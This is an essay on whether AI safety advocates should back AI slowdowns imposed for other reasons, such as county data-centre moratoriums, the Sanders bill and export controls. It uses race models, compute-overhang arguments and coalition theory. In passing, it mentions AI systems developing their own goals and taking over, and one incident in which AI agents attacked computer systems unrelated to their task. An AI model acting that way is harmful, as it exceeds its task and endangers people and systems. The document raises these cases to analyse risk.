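# Should AI safety advocates support slowdowns imposed for protectionist or political reasons?

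## Which restrictions are at issue, and what it means to support them

Governments and voters often restrict artificial intelligence (AI) for reasons other than preventing a catastrophe, such as lowering electricity bills, keeping a neighbourhood quiet, protecting an industry or holding back a rival state. Safety advocates are people and groups whose main aim in AI policy is to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They often want AI to advance more slowly, but they disagree about whether to help pass restrictions that others want for these other reasons.

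On 24 September 2026 the commissioners of Palm Beach County, Florida, unanimously approved a one-year moratorium on large new data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI. According to WIOD's *Palm Beach County Commission Gives Final Approval To One-Year Moratorium* (2026), it applies to proposed sites in unincorporated parts of the county with a peak load of at least 50 megawatts, and county staff will use the year to write rules on noise, water and other concerns. In *Trump's Mar-a-Lago neighbors vote for ban that defies the White House*, Prager quotes one supporter who feared higher power bills, noise and the depletion of water. A resident who cares little about these problems but thinks advanced AI could kill a great many people can speak for the moratorium, ask for changes to it, say nothing, or argue against it.

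Her fear has several possible grounds. Andy Masley, a blogger who mostly corrects false claims about the environmental impact of data centres, also worries about advanced AI, and he lists its dangers in an essay on the data centre backlash. People could use very capable AI as a weapon. Automated processes that no human can follow could come to control society. A small group could use AI to lock in a totalitarian government, or AI systems could develop goals of their own and override ours. Masley thinks experts disagree about how likely each danger is, and someone who takes even one of them seriously has a reason to want more time.

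Few people think this way. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a march in San Francisco on 21 March 2026 as the largest AI safety protest in American history, and about 200 people came. Six months earlier, hundreds had turned up to a planning meeting about one data centre in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents. This difference in turnout is much of the reason safety advocates think about allies.

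AI safety advocates most want to slow the development of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Developing one takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Compute depends on chips, buildings and electricity, so a law about any of these can affect AI even if its drafters never thought about safety. A mixed-motive restriction is a measure that limits AI and has backers who want it wholly or partly for reasons other than preventing catastrophe. Targeted safety regulation, by contrast, deals with dangerous AI systems directly, for instance by requiring developers to test their models, submit to audits or report incidents.

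### Motive, design and effect

Arguments about mixed-motive restrictions often don't distinguish between why people want a measure, what its text forbids, and what happens once it is in force, even though these may not match.

Three data centre restrictions from 2026 share a 50-megawatt threshold but were adopted for different reasons. Palm Beach County, Florida, set its threshold while it worked on rules about noise and water. Volusia County, also in Florida, prohibited data centres of 50 megawatts or more in its unincorporated areas in October. 93.1 Coast Country's *Volusia County Council Prohibits Large-Scale Data Centers in Unincorporated Lands* quotes a councilman who feared that heavy pumping from the aquifer would open sinkholes, and traces the threshold to a definition in state law. New York's executive order pauses state environmental permits at the same size for up to a year, according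 to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. All three restrictions would hinder a developer planning a 60-megawatt site, whatever the officials' reasons.

A restriction's effects are harder to judge from its text. Harford County, Maryland, passed a permanent ban on data centres in June 2026, but it had not allowed them before that either. The new law did end one landowner's hope of building one on his golf course. The ban may also be vulnerable in court. WCBM's *Harford County becomes first Maryland county to ban data centers* reports that one resident who opposed very large AI sites told the council that the bill failed to distinguish them from other data centres, and that a judge would ask the county for a definition it did not have. Restrictions can also lead to displacement, in which activity blocked in one place moves elsewhere instead of stopping. Understanding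 AI describes a developer that withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, and then proposed a similar one a hundred miles north.

A restriction can be weak even when its sponsor has good motives. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban data centre construction across the United States until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. When Sanders announced his plan, he spoke at length about humans losing control of the planet to AI, which safety advocates also fear. Yet Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* points out that the bill ties the end of the ban to AI being "safe and effective" without defining either word. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post by a writer who shares Sanders's fear, adds that existing data centres would keep running and that China would not slow down. The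 post offers a guess, without a calculation, that even a full year's freeze would delay frontier AI by only months, but the point about existing sites does not depend on that figure.

The reverse is possible too. Supporters of limits on selling advanced chips to China typically want the United States to keep its lead, and Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* argues that American leverage over the chip supply could, with careful use, support international coordination on AI safety. If so, a measure that began in national rivalry would have done a job that safety advocates want done. (The same article warns that long-lasting controls also push China to make its own chips.)

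Motive still matters, because the people who passed a measure will usually be the ones who amend it, enforce it or let it lapse, and their reasons help predict what they will do. Maine's legislature approved a bill to bar permits for data centres until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt one project with strong community support. That objection makes sense if the concern is a data centre's effect on its neighbours, but not if the concern is the AI that will be trained there, because local support does not make that AI any safer.

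### Four kinds of restriction

It helps to sort mixed-motive restrictions by whose interest they serve.

Some restrictions are motivated by national rivalry. The main tool is the export control, a legal limit on supplying goods, software or services to foreign countries or foreign nationals. One bill in Congress, which Transformer mentioned in the same issue, would ban sales to China of a type of machine for making advanced chips.

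Other restrictions protect industries or jobs. These include tariffs on imported hardware and laws that require a human driver in an autonomous truck. Understanding AI reports that union activists have had some success in slowing the adoption of self-driving vehicles in cities such as Boston.

Data centre bans stem from local interests, which vary from place to place. Niemeyer (2026), in *A Kentucky county becomes first in state to permanently ban data center*, reports that Woodford County acted to preserve farmland. Such bans are now common. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counted 46 ballot measures limiting data centres and one favouring them that American voters had decided by 13 November.

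The remaining kind of restriction is political control, where a government uses its power over AI to discipline a company or police speech. China's censorship rules for AI models are one example, and an order against a company that has fallen out of favour with the government would be another.

The word "protectionist" covers two of these kinds, because a protectionist restriction is any measure meant to shield domestic firms, workers or local interests from competition or cost. The kinds also mix. The Sanders bill combines a construction ban that suits local opponents, demands about sharing AI's economic gains, and export controls. In June 2026 the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models. Masley says the order was based on the models' cybersecurity capabilities, which is a safety reason on its face, though the government may have had other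 motives. Some restrictions, such as rules to protect children from chatbots, fit none of the four kinds. In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Peyton Hornberger of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI calls the harms these rules address acute, and separates them from existential and long-term risks.

### What "support" can mean

The resident in Palm Beach County can support the moratorium to different degrees. At a minimum, she can keep quiet about a popular claim, say about water, that she knows is false, because it helps a cause that might slow AI. Masley writes that many people ask him why he does not go along with such claims for the sake of AI safety. He thinks safety advocates would lose trust they need by doing so, because their own claims already sound extreme and listeners have to believe that advocates are honest about simple things.

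Advocates can go a step further and correct false claims while taking no side on the measure. This takes more effort than silence and can lose the measure votes, so it counts as support only in a weak sense. Staying neutral is also hard. Masley began with corrections, but he now suspects that the backlash is neutral to somewhat negative for AI safety, and he thinks most communities would accept data centres if they knew the real drawbacks and benefits.

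She could also bargain. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many safety advocates write, imagines asking a relative who is a county commissioner to slip a clause into a data centre ban that would stop AI companies from shipping untested models to the county. The commissioner doubts that a county has the power to do this, but the post's main aim is to get people thinking about what an untested model is. It also suggests adding clauses about frontier models to ballot measures, because even a losing measure puts its wording in front of many voters. The post does not treat a moratorium as good policy in itself, but accepts parts of one in exchange for a stake in it. One commenter replied that, for someone with a global worry, a local ban is plausibly neutral, because data centres move elsewhere, or even harmful, if they move to places where local laws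 cannot reach them. If the data centres did move, a county's clause on untested models would have little left to regulate.

Joining the coalition is a larger commitment, since it means supporting allies on a range of demands with people, money or a public endorsement. The Miami Herald reports that Humans First, a conservative anti-AI group chaired by a former Tea Party leader, grew out of the Center for AI Safety. Allies also promote their own messages. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes that AI threatens human survival, went to a protest in Britain organised jointly by a safety group and a left-leaning group. Understanding AI quotes his complaint that the mood was "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing", which he did not want to support.

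The strongest form of support is campaigning for the measure itself, which someone can do without thinking it good in its own right. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) makes a socialist case for a moratorium as leverage for winning democratic control over AI. A safety advocate could similarly campaign for a moratorium and seek mandatory testing as a condition for lifting it.

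An advocate can also oppose a restriction, to varying degrees. The post against Sanders's plan urges safety advocates not to spend political capital on moratoriums and to work instead for an international treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. But the ideal outcome, according to the post, is that the bill makes a pause respectable to discuss and then fails. Someone could want the bill to fail and still be glad that Sanders introduced it.

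### Four tests

How far a safety advocate should go depends on the measure, and four tests bear on the choice.

The first test is whether a restriction eases race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers or states to cut back on safety to stay ahead. A restriction passes if it slows the main competitors together, or if it leaves the leader with enough of a lead to spend time on safety. It fails if it holds back the more careful developers while others catch up, or if it drives the work to countries with weaker rules. Transformer calls that last outcome potentially the worst effect of an American moratorium, and regards the export controls in the Sanders bill as a stopgap against it. Many local bans will be too small to affect the race either way.

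A rule is legitimate if people, including those who dislike its result, accept it as properly made and fairly applied. Open hearings, published reasons and equal treatment of similar firms all count in a rule's favor. A rule fails if officials hide their real reasons, rely on claims they know to be false, or single out one company without showing why. The evidence from Harford County is mixed. Residents could speak at meetings over two months, and dozens did. But the golf course owner, who wanted strict regulation instead of a ban, objected that the county had used emergency legislation and had put no supporting studies in the public record. He had money at stake, but someone with no stake could raise the same procedural objection.

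A coalition is durable if its members keep supporting each other's aims after their shared demand is met or defeated. The best evidence is support that brings the ally little direct benefit. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, for example, won contract protections against AI in its 2023 strike and still endorsed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024. A coalition is not durable if neighbours who oppose a data centre stop campaigning once the project is dropped, which Understanding AI says may well happen, or if the larger partners give up safety demands to win their own. Transformer describes safety as "a very junior partner" in the present coalition against AI.

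The last test is whether a restriction makes later safety regulation, such as testing, audits or incident reporting, easier to enact. It could do so by giving an agency relevant expertise or by giving companies a reason to negotiate. But the post on Sanders's plan warns that opponents may dismiss every later proposal as left-wing environmentalism in safety language. Another danger is preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. If Congress responded to a patchwork of local bans with a broad enough override, state safety laws could be overridden too. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* recommends that any federal moratorium containing federal rules expressly preserve state and local authority over data centres, though such a clause would not by itself save a state law on model testing. Masley worries that a politician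 who has backed a moratorium may already have gained the credit for being tough on AI, so the next person to propose rules for frontier models would have to explain why a second bill is necessary. He says the public might get both, but that he really does not know.

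## How a slowdown changes risk: the time it buys and the lead it alters

Safety advocates who would accept almost any slowdown mainly want more time. Researchers do not yet know how to control AI systems much more capable than people, governments have few rules for such systems, and the public has had little chance to decide what it wants. A delay could let all three make more progress before dangerous systems arrive. On this reasoning, the motive for a slowdown doesn't matter, because a month lost to a dispute about well water delays a developer as much as a month lost to a safety test.

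In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued for considering a slowdown when, in her experience, most people who feared extinction from AI dismissed the idea. She complained of a double standard, because they would spend a decade and a half trying to design a benevolent superintelligence yet thought it hopelessly ambitious to get people to build AI more slowly. She had no strong view on whether anyone should take any particular step to slow AI, but thought the first guess should be "probably". Her definition of slowing dangerous AI includes reducing the overall speed of progress, moving effort from riskier work to safer work, and halting some kinds of work until people can be confident of their safety. The possible means she lists include limiting compute through rules on production and trade, and negotiating with developers or paying them to stop, even if they never come to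 agree about the danger.

Grace also objected to dismissing a delay because it is only temporary. She thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume, and that small obstacles can hold up very valuable technologies. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This is a good example against the idea that technological progress is inevitable, but a poor guide to AI now. Hardly anyone was trying to make penicillin in the 1930s, whereas several very rich companies are trying to build frontier models and will look for a way round any obstacle.

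Zach Stein-Perlman's sequence of posts *Slowing AI* examines the question in terms of existential risk. He expects some ways of slowing AI to be great and others to be bad, and he thinks "slowing AI" is often a poor description of the real goal. He would rather extend "crunch time", the period shortly before dangerous AI arrives, and slow the risky kinds of work in particular. For example, a law that delayed a chatbot for dentists by a year would slow AI without advancing this goal.

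### Who slows down, when, and what they do with the time

A slowdown can delay the wrong developers. In an objection that Grace collected, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that safety advocates who try to slow AI will mostly slow the United States, and that their criticism will mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies. More reckless developers would then reach advanced AI first.

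Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation, and they may also steal American algorithms and models. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, points out in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that if American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal, so they would slow down too. A month's delay in the United States would then shorten the American lead by less than a month, though how much less depends on how far Chinese developers rely on American work.

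Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' head start in research. If so, American companies could slow their research and keep that advantage, but a shortage of chips or data centers would reduce it. The argument therefore supports limits on what developers do with their computers much better than it supports a ban on building new data centers.

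The value of a slowdown also depends on when it happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive anyone effectively. He compares slowing down then to work on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are well worth studying, and they also worry him more. By his account, AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026, and in one recent incident a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

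A slowdown may be worth more just before AI becomes dangerous than it is earlier, but an advocate who waits for that moment may not get one. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work less well than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. Westover adds that a company with poor security can lose its discoveries to thieves before it has built anything dangerous itself.

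People who want a slowdown also disagree widely about how long it should last. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its forecasters see a shorter delay as useful mainly for arranging a longer one. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean propose a limit that they think would gain about a year. They say a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover and recommend using it to put a more durable policy in place. On this view, the politics around a short delay matter more than its length.

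Someone also has to use the extra time for safety work. When Anthropic delayed a training run in late 2026, it moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. A construction moratorium gives a company no particular reason to reassign staff this way, and it could even reduce safety research. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company devotes 64 per cent of its compute to making models more capable and 4 per cent to other research, including safety. If a restriction took away a tenth of the company's compute and these shares stayed the same, safety research would also lose a tenth of its compute. Larsen and Dean instead propose changing the shares, and in their example the share for making models more capable falls to 19 per cent while the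 share for other research rises to 11 per cent.

### Compute overhang

A pause can also increase risk later by creating a compute overhang, which is computing power or know-how that builds up during the pause and allows a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose a law bans large training runs for a year while chipmakers keep selling chips. In the LessWrong post *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) assumes that compute grows by about 180 per cent a year, or 2.8-fold. At that rate, the first training run after the ban could use 2.8 times as much compute as the last one before it. After a two-year ban, it could use nearly eight times as much.

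Without the ban, developers would have had at least as many chips on the same date, but they would also have built models in between. Researchers would have found faults in those models, legislators would have reacted to them, and everyone else would have had some practice living with them. This is why some of the people Grace talked to thought fast progress now might be safer. It could make progress smoother, which might matter more than the number of years.

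Know-how can accumulate in the same way. If researchers keep finding better training methods while a rule stops them from training, they can apply them all at once when the rule ends. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, wants to avoid this by letting training continue. A developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new model version. For a set number of days, perhaps ten at first and up to ninety later, the developer could use that version only for safety tests.

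The severity of a hardware overhang depends on what the restriction stops. A ban on training lets chips accumulate, while a limit on chips or data centres leaves fewer to accumulate. Overhang is therefore a weaker objection to the restrictions that rivals, industries and neighbours tend to want than to a pause designed by safety advocates. The objection still applies to some extent, because companies may store chips they have no data centre for or send them abroad, and researchers can keep improving their methods with the computers they already have.

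How a restriction ends also matters. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position, but he is more favorable to "pacing", which means adjusting the speed up or down as circumstances require. A moratorium with a fixed end date might release the whole overhang at once, whereas a limit that a regulator loosens step by step would not. Defenders of a long pause can reply that an overhang is dangerous only if the pause ends before researchers have solved the safety problem. That is true, but a pause that depends on allies who support it for other reasons is likely to end when those allies have what they want.

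### A race between two developers

Besides providing more time, a restriction can change who is ahead and by how much. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race in which developers can move faster by neglecting safety.

In the model, each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility between the teams and ranges from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

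Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. If it goes just below, its AI will work with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, and since it values its own success at 1, winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI will work with probability *s* and the follower will get 1 − *e* when it does, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average. The follower therefore undercuts the leader when

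*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can sustain a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, or total safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

Suppose the lead is 0.4 and hostility is 0.5. If the leader took every precaution, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.6, which it would prefer to the 0.5 it gets from the leader's success. So the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.8. The follower would then have to go below 0.4 to win, and it gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 by staying behind, so it has no reason to take fewer precautions. The risk of disaster is 20 per cent. The table shows how different restrictions change this result.

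| Situation | Lead (Δ) | Hostility (*e*) | Leader's safety (*s*) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Slows the follower, hostility stays the same | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| Slows the follower and makes it fully hostile | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Slows only the leader | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Slows both by the same amount | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

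A restriction on a rival can therefore remove the risk or double it, depending on how the rival reacts. With a lead of 0.6, the risk is back at 20 per cent once hostility reaches 0.75, and any further hostility makes the restriction harmful. The hostility that matters here is the follower's, because the follower decides whether to undercut and is also the one the restriction hurts.

The numbers only illustrate the direction of each effect. Nobody knows how to express a real lead in units of safety, or how many months 0.4 would be.

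Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. If the maximum is 1 and the teams know each other's capabilities, their formula gives a risk of about 67 per cent for two fully hostile teams, 83 per cent for five such teams, and 42 per cent for two teams with hostility of 0.5.

The oddest result in Armstrong and colleagues' race model is that two fully hostile teams face a lower risk when they know nobody's capability, not even their own (50 per cent), than when everything is public (67 per cent). This counts against safety proposals that rely on disclosure, such as Larsen and Dean's plan for audited reports of how companies use their compute. But those reports are meant to let a company prove to competitors that it is slowing down as it says, and the teams in the model never make promises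 that need checking. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

The model assumes everyone is equally hostile, though the paper mentions unequal hostility as a possible refinement. The same inequality suggests what effect this refinement would have. For example, a leading American company might have an American rival close behind (Δ = 0.1, *e* = 0.2) and a much more hostile foreign rival further back (Δ = 0.4, *e* = 1). The leader could choose a safety level of 0.5 if it faced only the American rival, but the foreign rival limits it to 0.4. A national restriction that sets both American companies back by 0.1 leaves the gap between them unchanged but cuts the leader's advantage over the foreign rival to 0.3, raising the risk from 60 to 70 per cent.

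### What the race model leaves out

The last row of the table conflicts with the argument that extra time reduces risk. If a restriction slows both developers equally, the lead and the risk stay the same, whether the delay lasts a week or a decade. Extra time has no value in the model because teams choose their level of safety but never learn to achieve it with less effort.

To add learning to the model, suppose that a delay lets researchers halve the speed lost to each precaution, so that a team's score becomes *c* − *s*/2. The follower then has to give up twice as much safety to gain the same speed, and the leader can maintain a safety level of up to 2Δ/*e*. In the table, a restriction that slowed only the leader and cut its advantage to 0.2 raised the risk to 60 per cent. If precautions slow teams half as much, the risk returns to 20 per cent. So a delay can make up for a lost lead if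 researchers learn enough during it. It is unclear whether they would learn that much in a few months, and the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland suggests that informed guesses vary widely.

In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter proposed adding a government regulator to the model. Another suggested that developers may need some safety anyway to make a product that works, which would remove part of the conflict between safety and speed. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, doubts the comparison with an arms race, because one side can win an arms race, but with AI the eventual winner may be the AI itself. The race model allows for disasters that nobody wins, but it assumes that every team knows the odds of disaster. A developer that underestimates those odds will skip precautions it would otherwise take, so persuading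 developers of the danger could reduce the risk without changing anyone's lead.

The models that forecasters were using in 2026 estimate how quickly compute, experiments, and human and AI researchers produce more capable systems. Forecasters can use them to estimate when a given capability will arrive and how a policy would change that date. The models don't cover strategic responses, such as whether a rival would react to the policy by cutting corners.

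### Why six weeks can shrink to a few days

Anthropic supplied a useful test case on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on very large amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

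A day later, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate is small because Anthropic recovers most of the lost time. Pretraining is only one of several ways to improve AI, and the others did not stop. Researchers can keep running experiments, looking for better algorithms, preparing data and improving existing models, and the computers reserved for pretraining can do other work in the meantime. When pretraining begins, it can use what they have learned since November, so the new model may be better than the one they would have started six weeks earlier.

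Larsen and Dean argue that a proposal slows AI development only if it reduces an input, such as compute or labour, or makes developers use their inputs less efficiently. If developers can replace the missing input with another, the delay shrinks. Larsen and Dean's own proposal is harder to get round because it caps the share of compute that companies may spend on all work that makes models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

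Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both using the AI Futures Project's latest model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Unlike the six weeks of pretraining, these waits cause delays longer than the waits, because they apply to each new model and each model helps to make the next. The delays are still far short of a year or two, since researchers keep working during every wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo would ideally combine a wait with a cap on compute, because the cap works immediately and the wait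 does more in the long run.

Amodei's description of the six weeks is in some tension with the forecast. If Anthropic's models fall only a few days behind where they would have been, the company has given up little of its lead, and the world has gained little time. Almost all the benefit would then come from the alignment and security work of those 100 or so employees and their colleagues. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause changed Anthropic's plans at all, since the company might have just finished a round of pretraining and had other work for its computers. Another thought the transfer of staff was a real sacrifice.

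Lifland calls the figures for the waiting period highly uncertain, and they depend on disputed assumptions about how AI improves. ronbodkin built a variant of the AI Futures Project's model in which AI gets better more slowly at judging whether a research result will hold up in the real world. That change alone moves the forecast arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. This 20-month shift is larger than the effect of any policy described here.

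The point about inputs does not depend on those dates, and it also applies to restrictions adopted for reasons other than safety. If a county turns away a data centre for a year, one developer loses one future source of compute. That developer can rent computers elsewhere, get more out of the chips it has, or put more effort into algorithms. Frontier AI will therefore be delayed less than the data centre, and the size of the difference depends on how many developers face the same shortage at once.

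## Why groups with different motives ally, and when the alliance lasts

Safety advocates are too few to pass many restrictions alone, so they need partners, who usually want something else. Economists have a well-known theory of such partnerships, called "bootleggers and Baptists" after two groups that both wanted bars to close on Sundays.

In 1976, the economist Bruce Yandle took a government job reviewing proposed regulations. He had collected examples of rules that cost a great deal and achieved little, and he expected to teach the regulators some economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalls that many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that companies did not always oppose the costly rules, and that some feared he would get rid of them. He came to think that companies and workers want regulators to protect them from competition, technological change and losses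 that threaten profits and jobs.

Bruce Yandle used Sunday closing laws as his model. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut legal competitors for a day. Politicians could give voters a respectable reason for backing the laws, and regulators found them easy to administer.

Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), adds that bootleggers usually care about the details of a rule and Baptists about its principle. Some Baptists might have liked a law against drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would never have backed one, since it would have cost them customers. They wanted a ban on legal sales, and they could rely on the Baptists to make sure that the bars stayed shut. (His main real example is an American law of 1977 that made new coal power stations install expensive cleaning equipment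 even if they burned clean coal, which pleased the producers of dirty coal.)

On this theory, a partner's selfish motive is less of a threat to a safety advocate than the wording the partner will accept. Where their aims differ, the wording will tend to serve the partner's material interest, and the advocate may end up defending a rule that doesn't address the danger.

### Who the bootleggers are in AI policy

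The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts safety advocates as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere but worries that leading developers will use public fear to obtain rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Competition gives these developers a motive, since five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80 per cent since 2023. They also know far more about their models than legislators do, which helps them influence details such as which developers a law covers.

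R Street gives no example of an AI law that a leading developer shaped in this way, and much of the industry's money has gone to fighting regulation. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (funds that can spend unlimited sums on American elections) that started with more than $100 million. Its backers include Greg Brockman of OpenAI, a company we would expect to support regulation if R Street's argument were right.

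Unions and neighbours fit the theory less neatly. Someone who campaigns against a data centre does want to stop it, whereas a bootlegger doesn't want people to drink less. But the point about details still holds. According to Understanding AI, the contract that Hollywood writers won in 2023 bars studios from using generative AI to replace writers, or making them rewrite AI-generated scripts at the lower rate for rewrites. Writers may use AI themselves if the company agrees. Studios could follow all these terms while frontier models became much more dangerous. Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie who writes about the politics of AI, told the podcast ChinaTalk in 2026 that he expects accountants, lawyers and other professions to lobby for similar protection through laws that reserve their work for humans.

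Yandle also lists clues that bootleggers are at work, such as a rule that treats newcomers more strictly than existing firms. A moratorium on new data centres is such a rule. Most big developers want to build, so few are likely to welcome it, but a company that already had enough computers could gain if its competitors couldn't get more.

His 1983 article also explains how such alliances end. New technology, population shifts, unexpected changes in cost or new information can persuade one partner that the rule no longer benefits it. The alliance against data centres could end in at least two of these ways. Developers could offer a town enough money to change its mind, and Leicht thinks they could probably buy off the most local resistance. Or residents could learn that a site will use less water than they feared. In either case, safety advocates would still have the same reasons to worry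 about AI.

### Leicht's case against a broad movement

Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that a mass movement would have to appeal to worries about jobs, the environment, inequality or the power of technology companies, because most people who favour AI regulation are not thinking about extinction. These grievances are more popular and easier to explain than extinction risk. Leicht expects them to take over the movement and doubts its founders could stop this, because they would have no stable safety demand to hold members together.

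Leicht thinks AI safety lacks such a demand because useful policies change with the technology. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, or around a rule for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, he says its demand would already have been unworkable when he wrote. Experts can drop an outdated proposal quickly, but members of a mass movement often joined because of it and may see a change as a betrayal. He compares this to the British campaign to leave the European Union, which united people with very different reasons behind one policy but could not easily rally them around another issue.

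Progress would also be hard to measure. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could tell from road deaths whether they were succeeding. Nobody can measure extinction risk this way, and some apparent victories may be harmful. A crowd might celebrate if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models and used them only internally, but some of the worst dangers come from models inside the companies.

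Leicht also objects that organising support could undermine the support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he believes they did so partly because the opposition looked genuine. If safety donors had visibly organised that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as manufactured. Protesters' worst behaviour would also reflect badly on experts who had nothing to do with them. He prefers narrow groups that speak for one constituency, and his model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

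The objection about manufactured support is now weaker. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that by June 2026 more than 800 groups in 49 states were opposing some 1,500 planned data centres. Opposition on that scale does not need safety donors to start it. But Spotlight PA also describes it as many separate fights that only look like one movement from a distance, so there may be no single organisation for safety advocates to join or steer.

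### Why a safety clause is easy to cut

In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* (2025), Leicht thinks safety advocates will usually fail too if they skip the movement and ask for a clause in another group's bill. In his account, child safety groups, unions and safety advocates could all oppose a ban on state AI laws because it threatened every group's favourite policy. But when they try to write a law together, each group has its own priorities, and a union has little reason to support a rule on frontier models if it can get a simpler law about jobs.

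A bill also has to survive a lot of bargaining. If deleting a clause on frontier models would win over the industry or one reluctant legislator, the clause survives only if other groups are willing to risk their own bill for it. Leicht sees few reasons to expect that. He thinks super PACs make the problem worse, because they may be unable to defeat a popular child safety bill but can tell legislators to remove the part few voters have heard of. Other groups might then conclude that safety advocates attract opposition and stop inviting them to meetings.

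In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, a bill to protect children from chatbots needs 51 votes to pass. Its sponsor has added a clause that requires developers to test frontier models.

| | Clause has few defenders | Clause has more defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the bill with or without the clause | 46 | 46 |
| Vote for it only with the clause | 3 | 9 |
| Vote for it only without the clause | 8 | 8 |
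| Vote against it either way | 43 | 37 |
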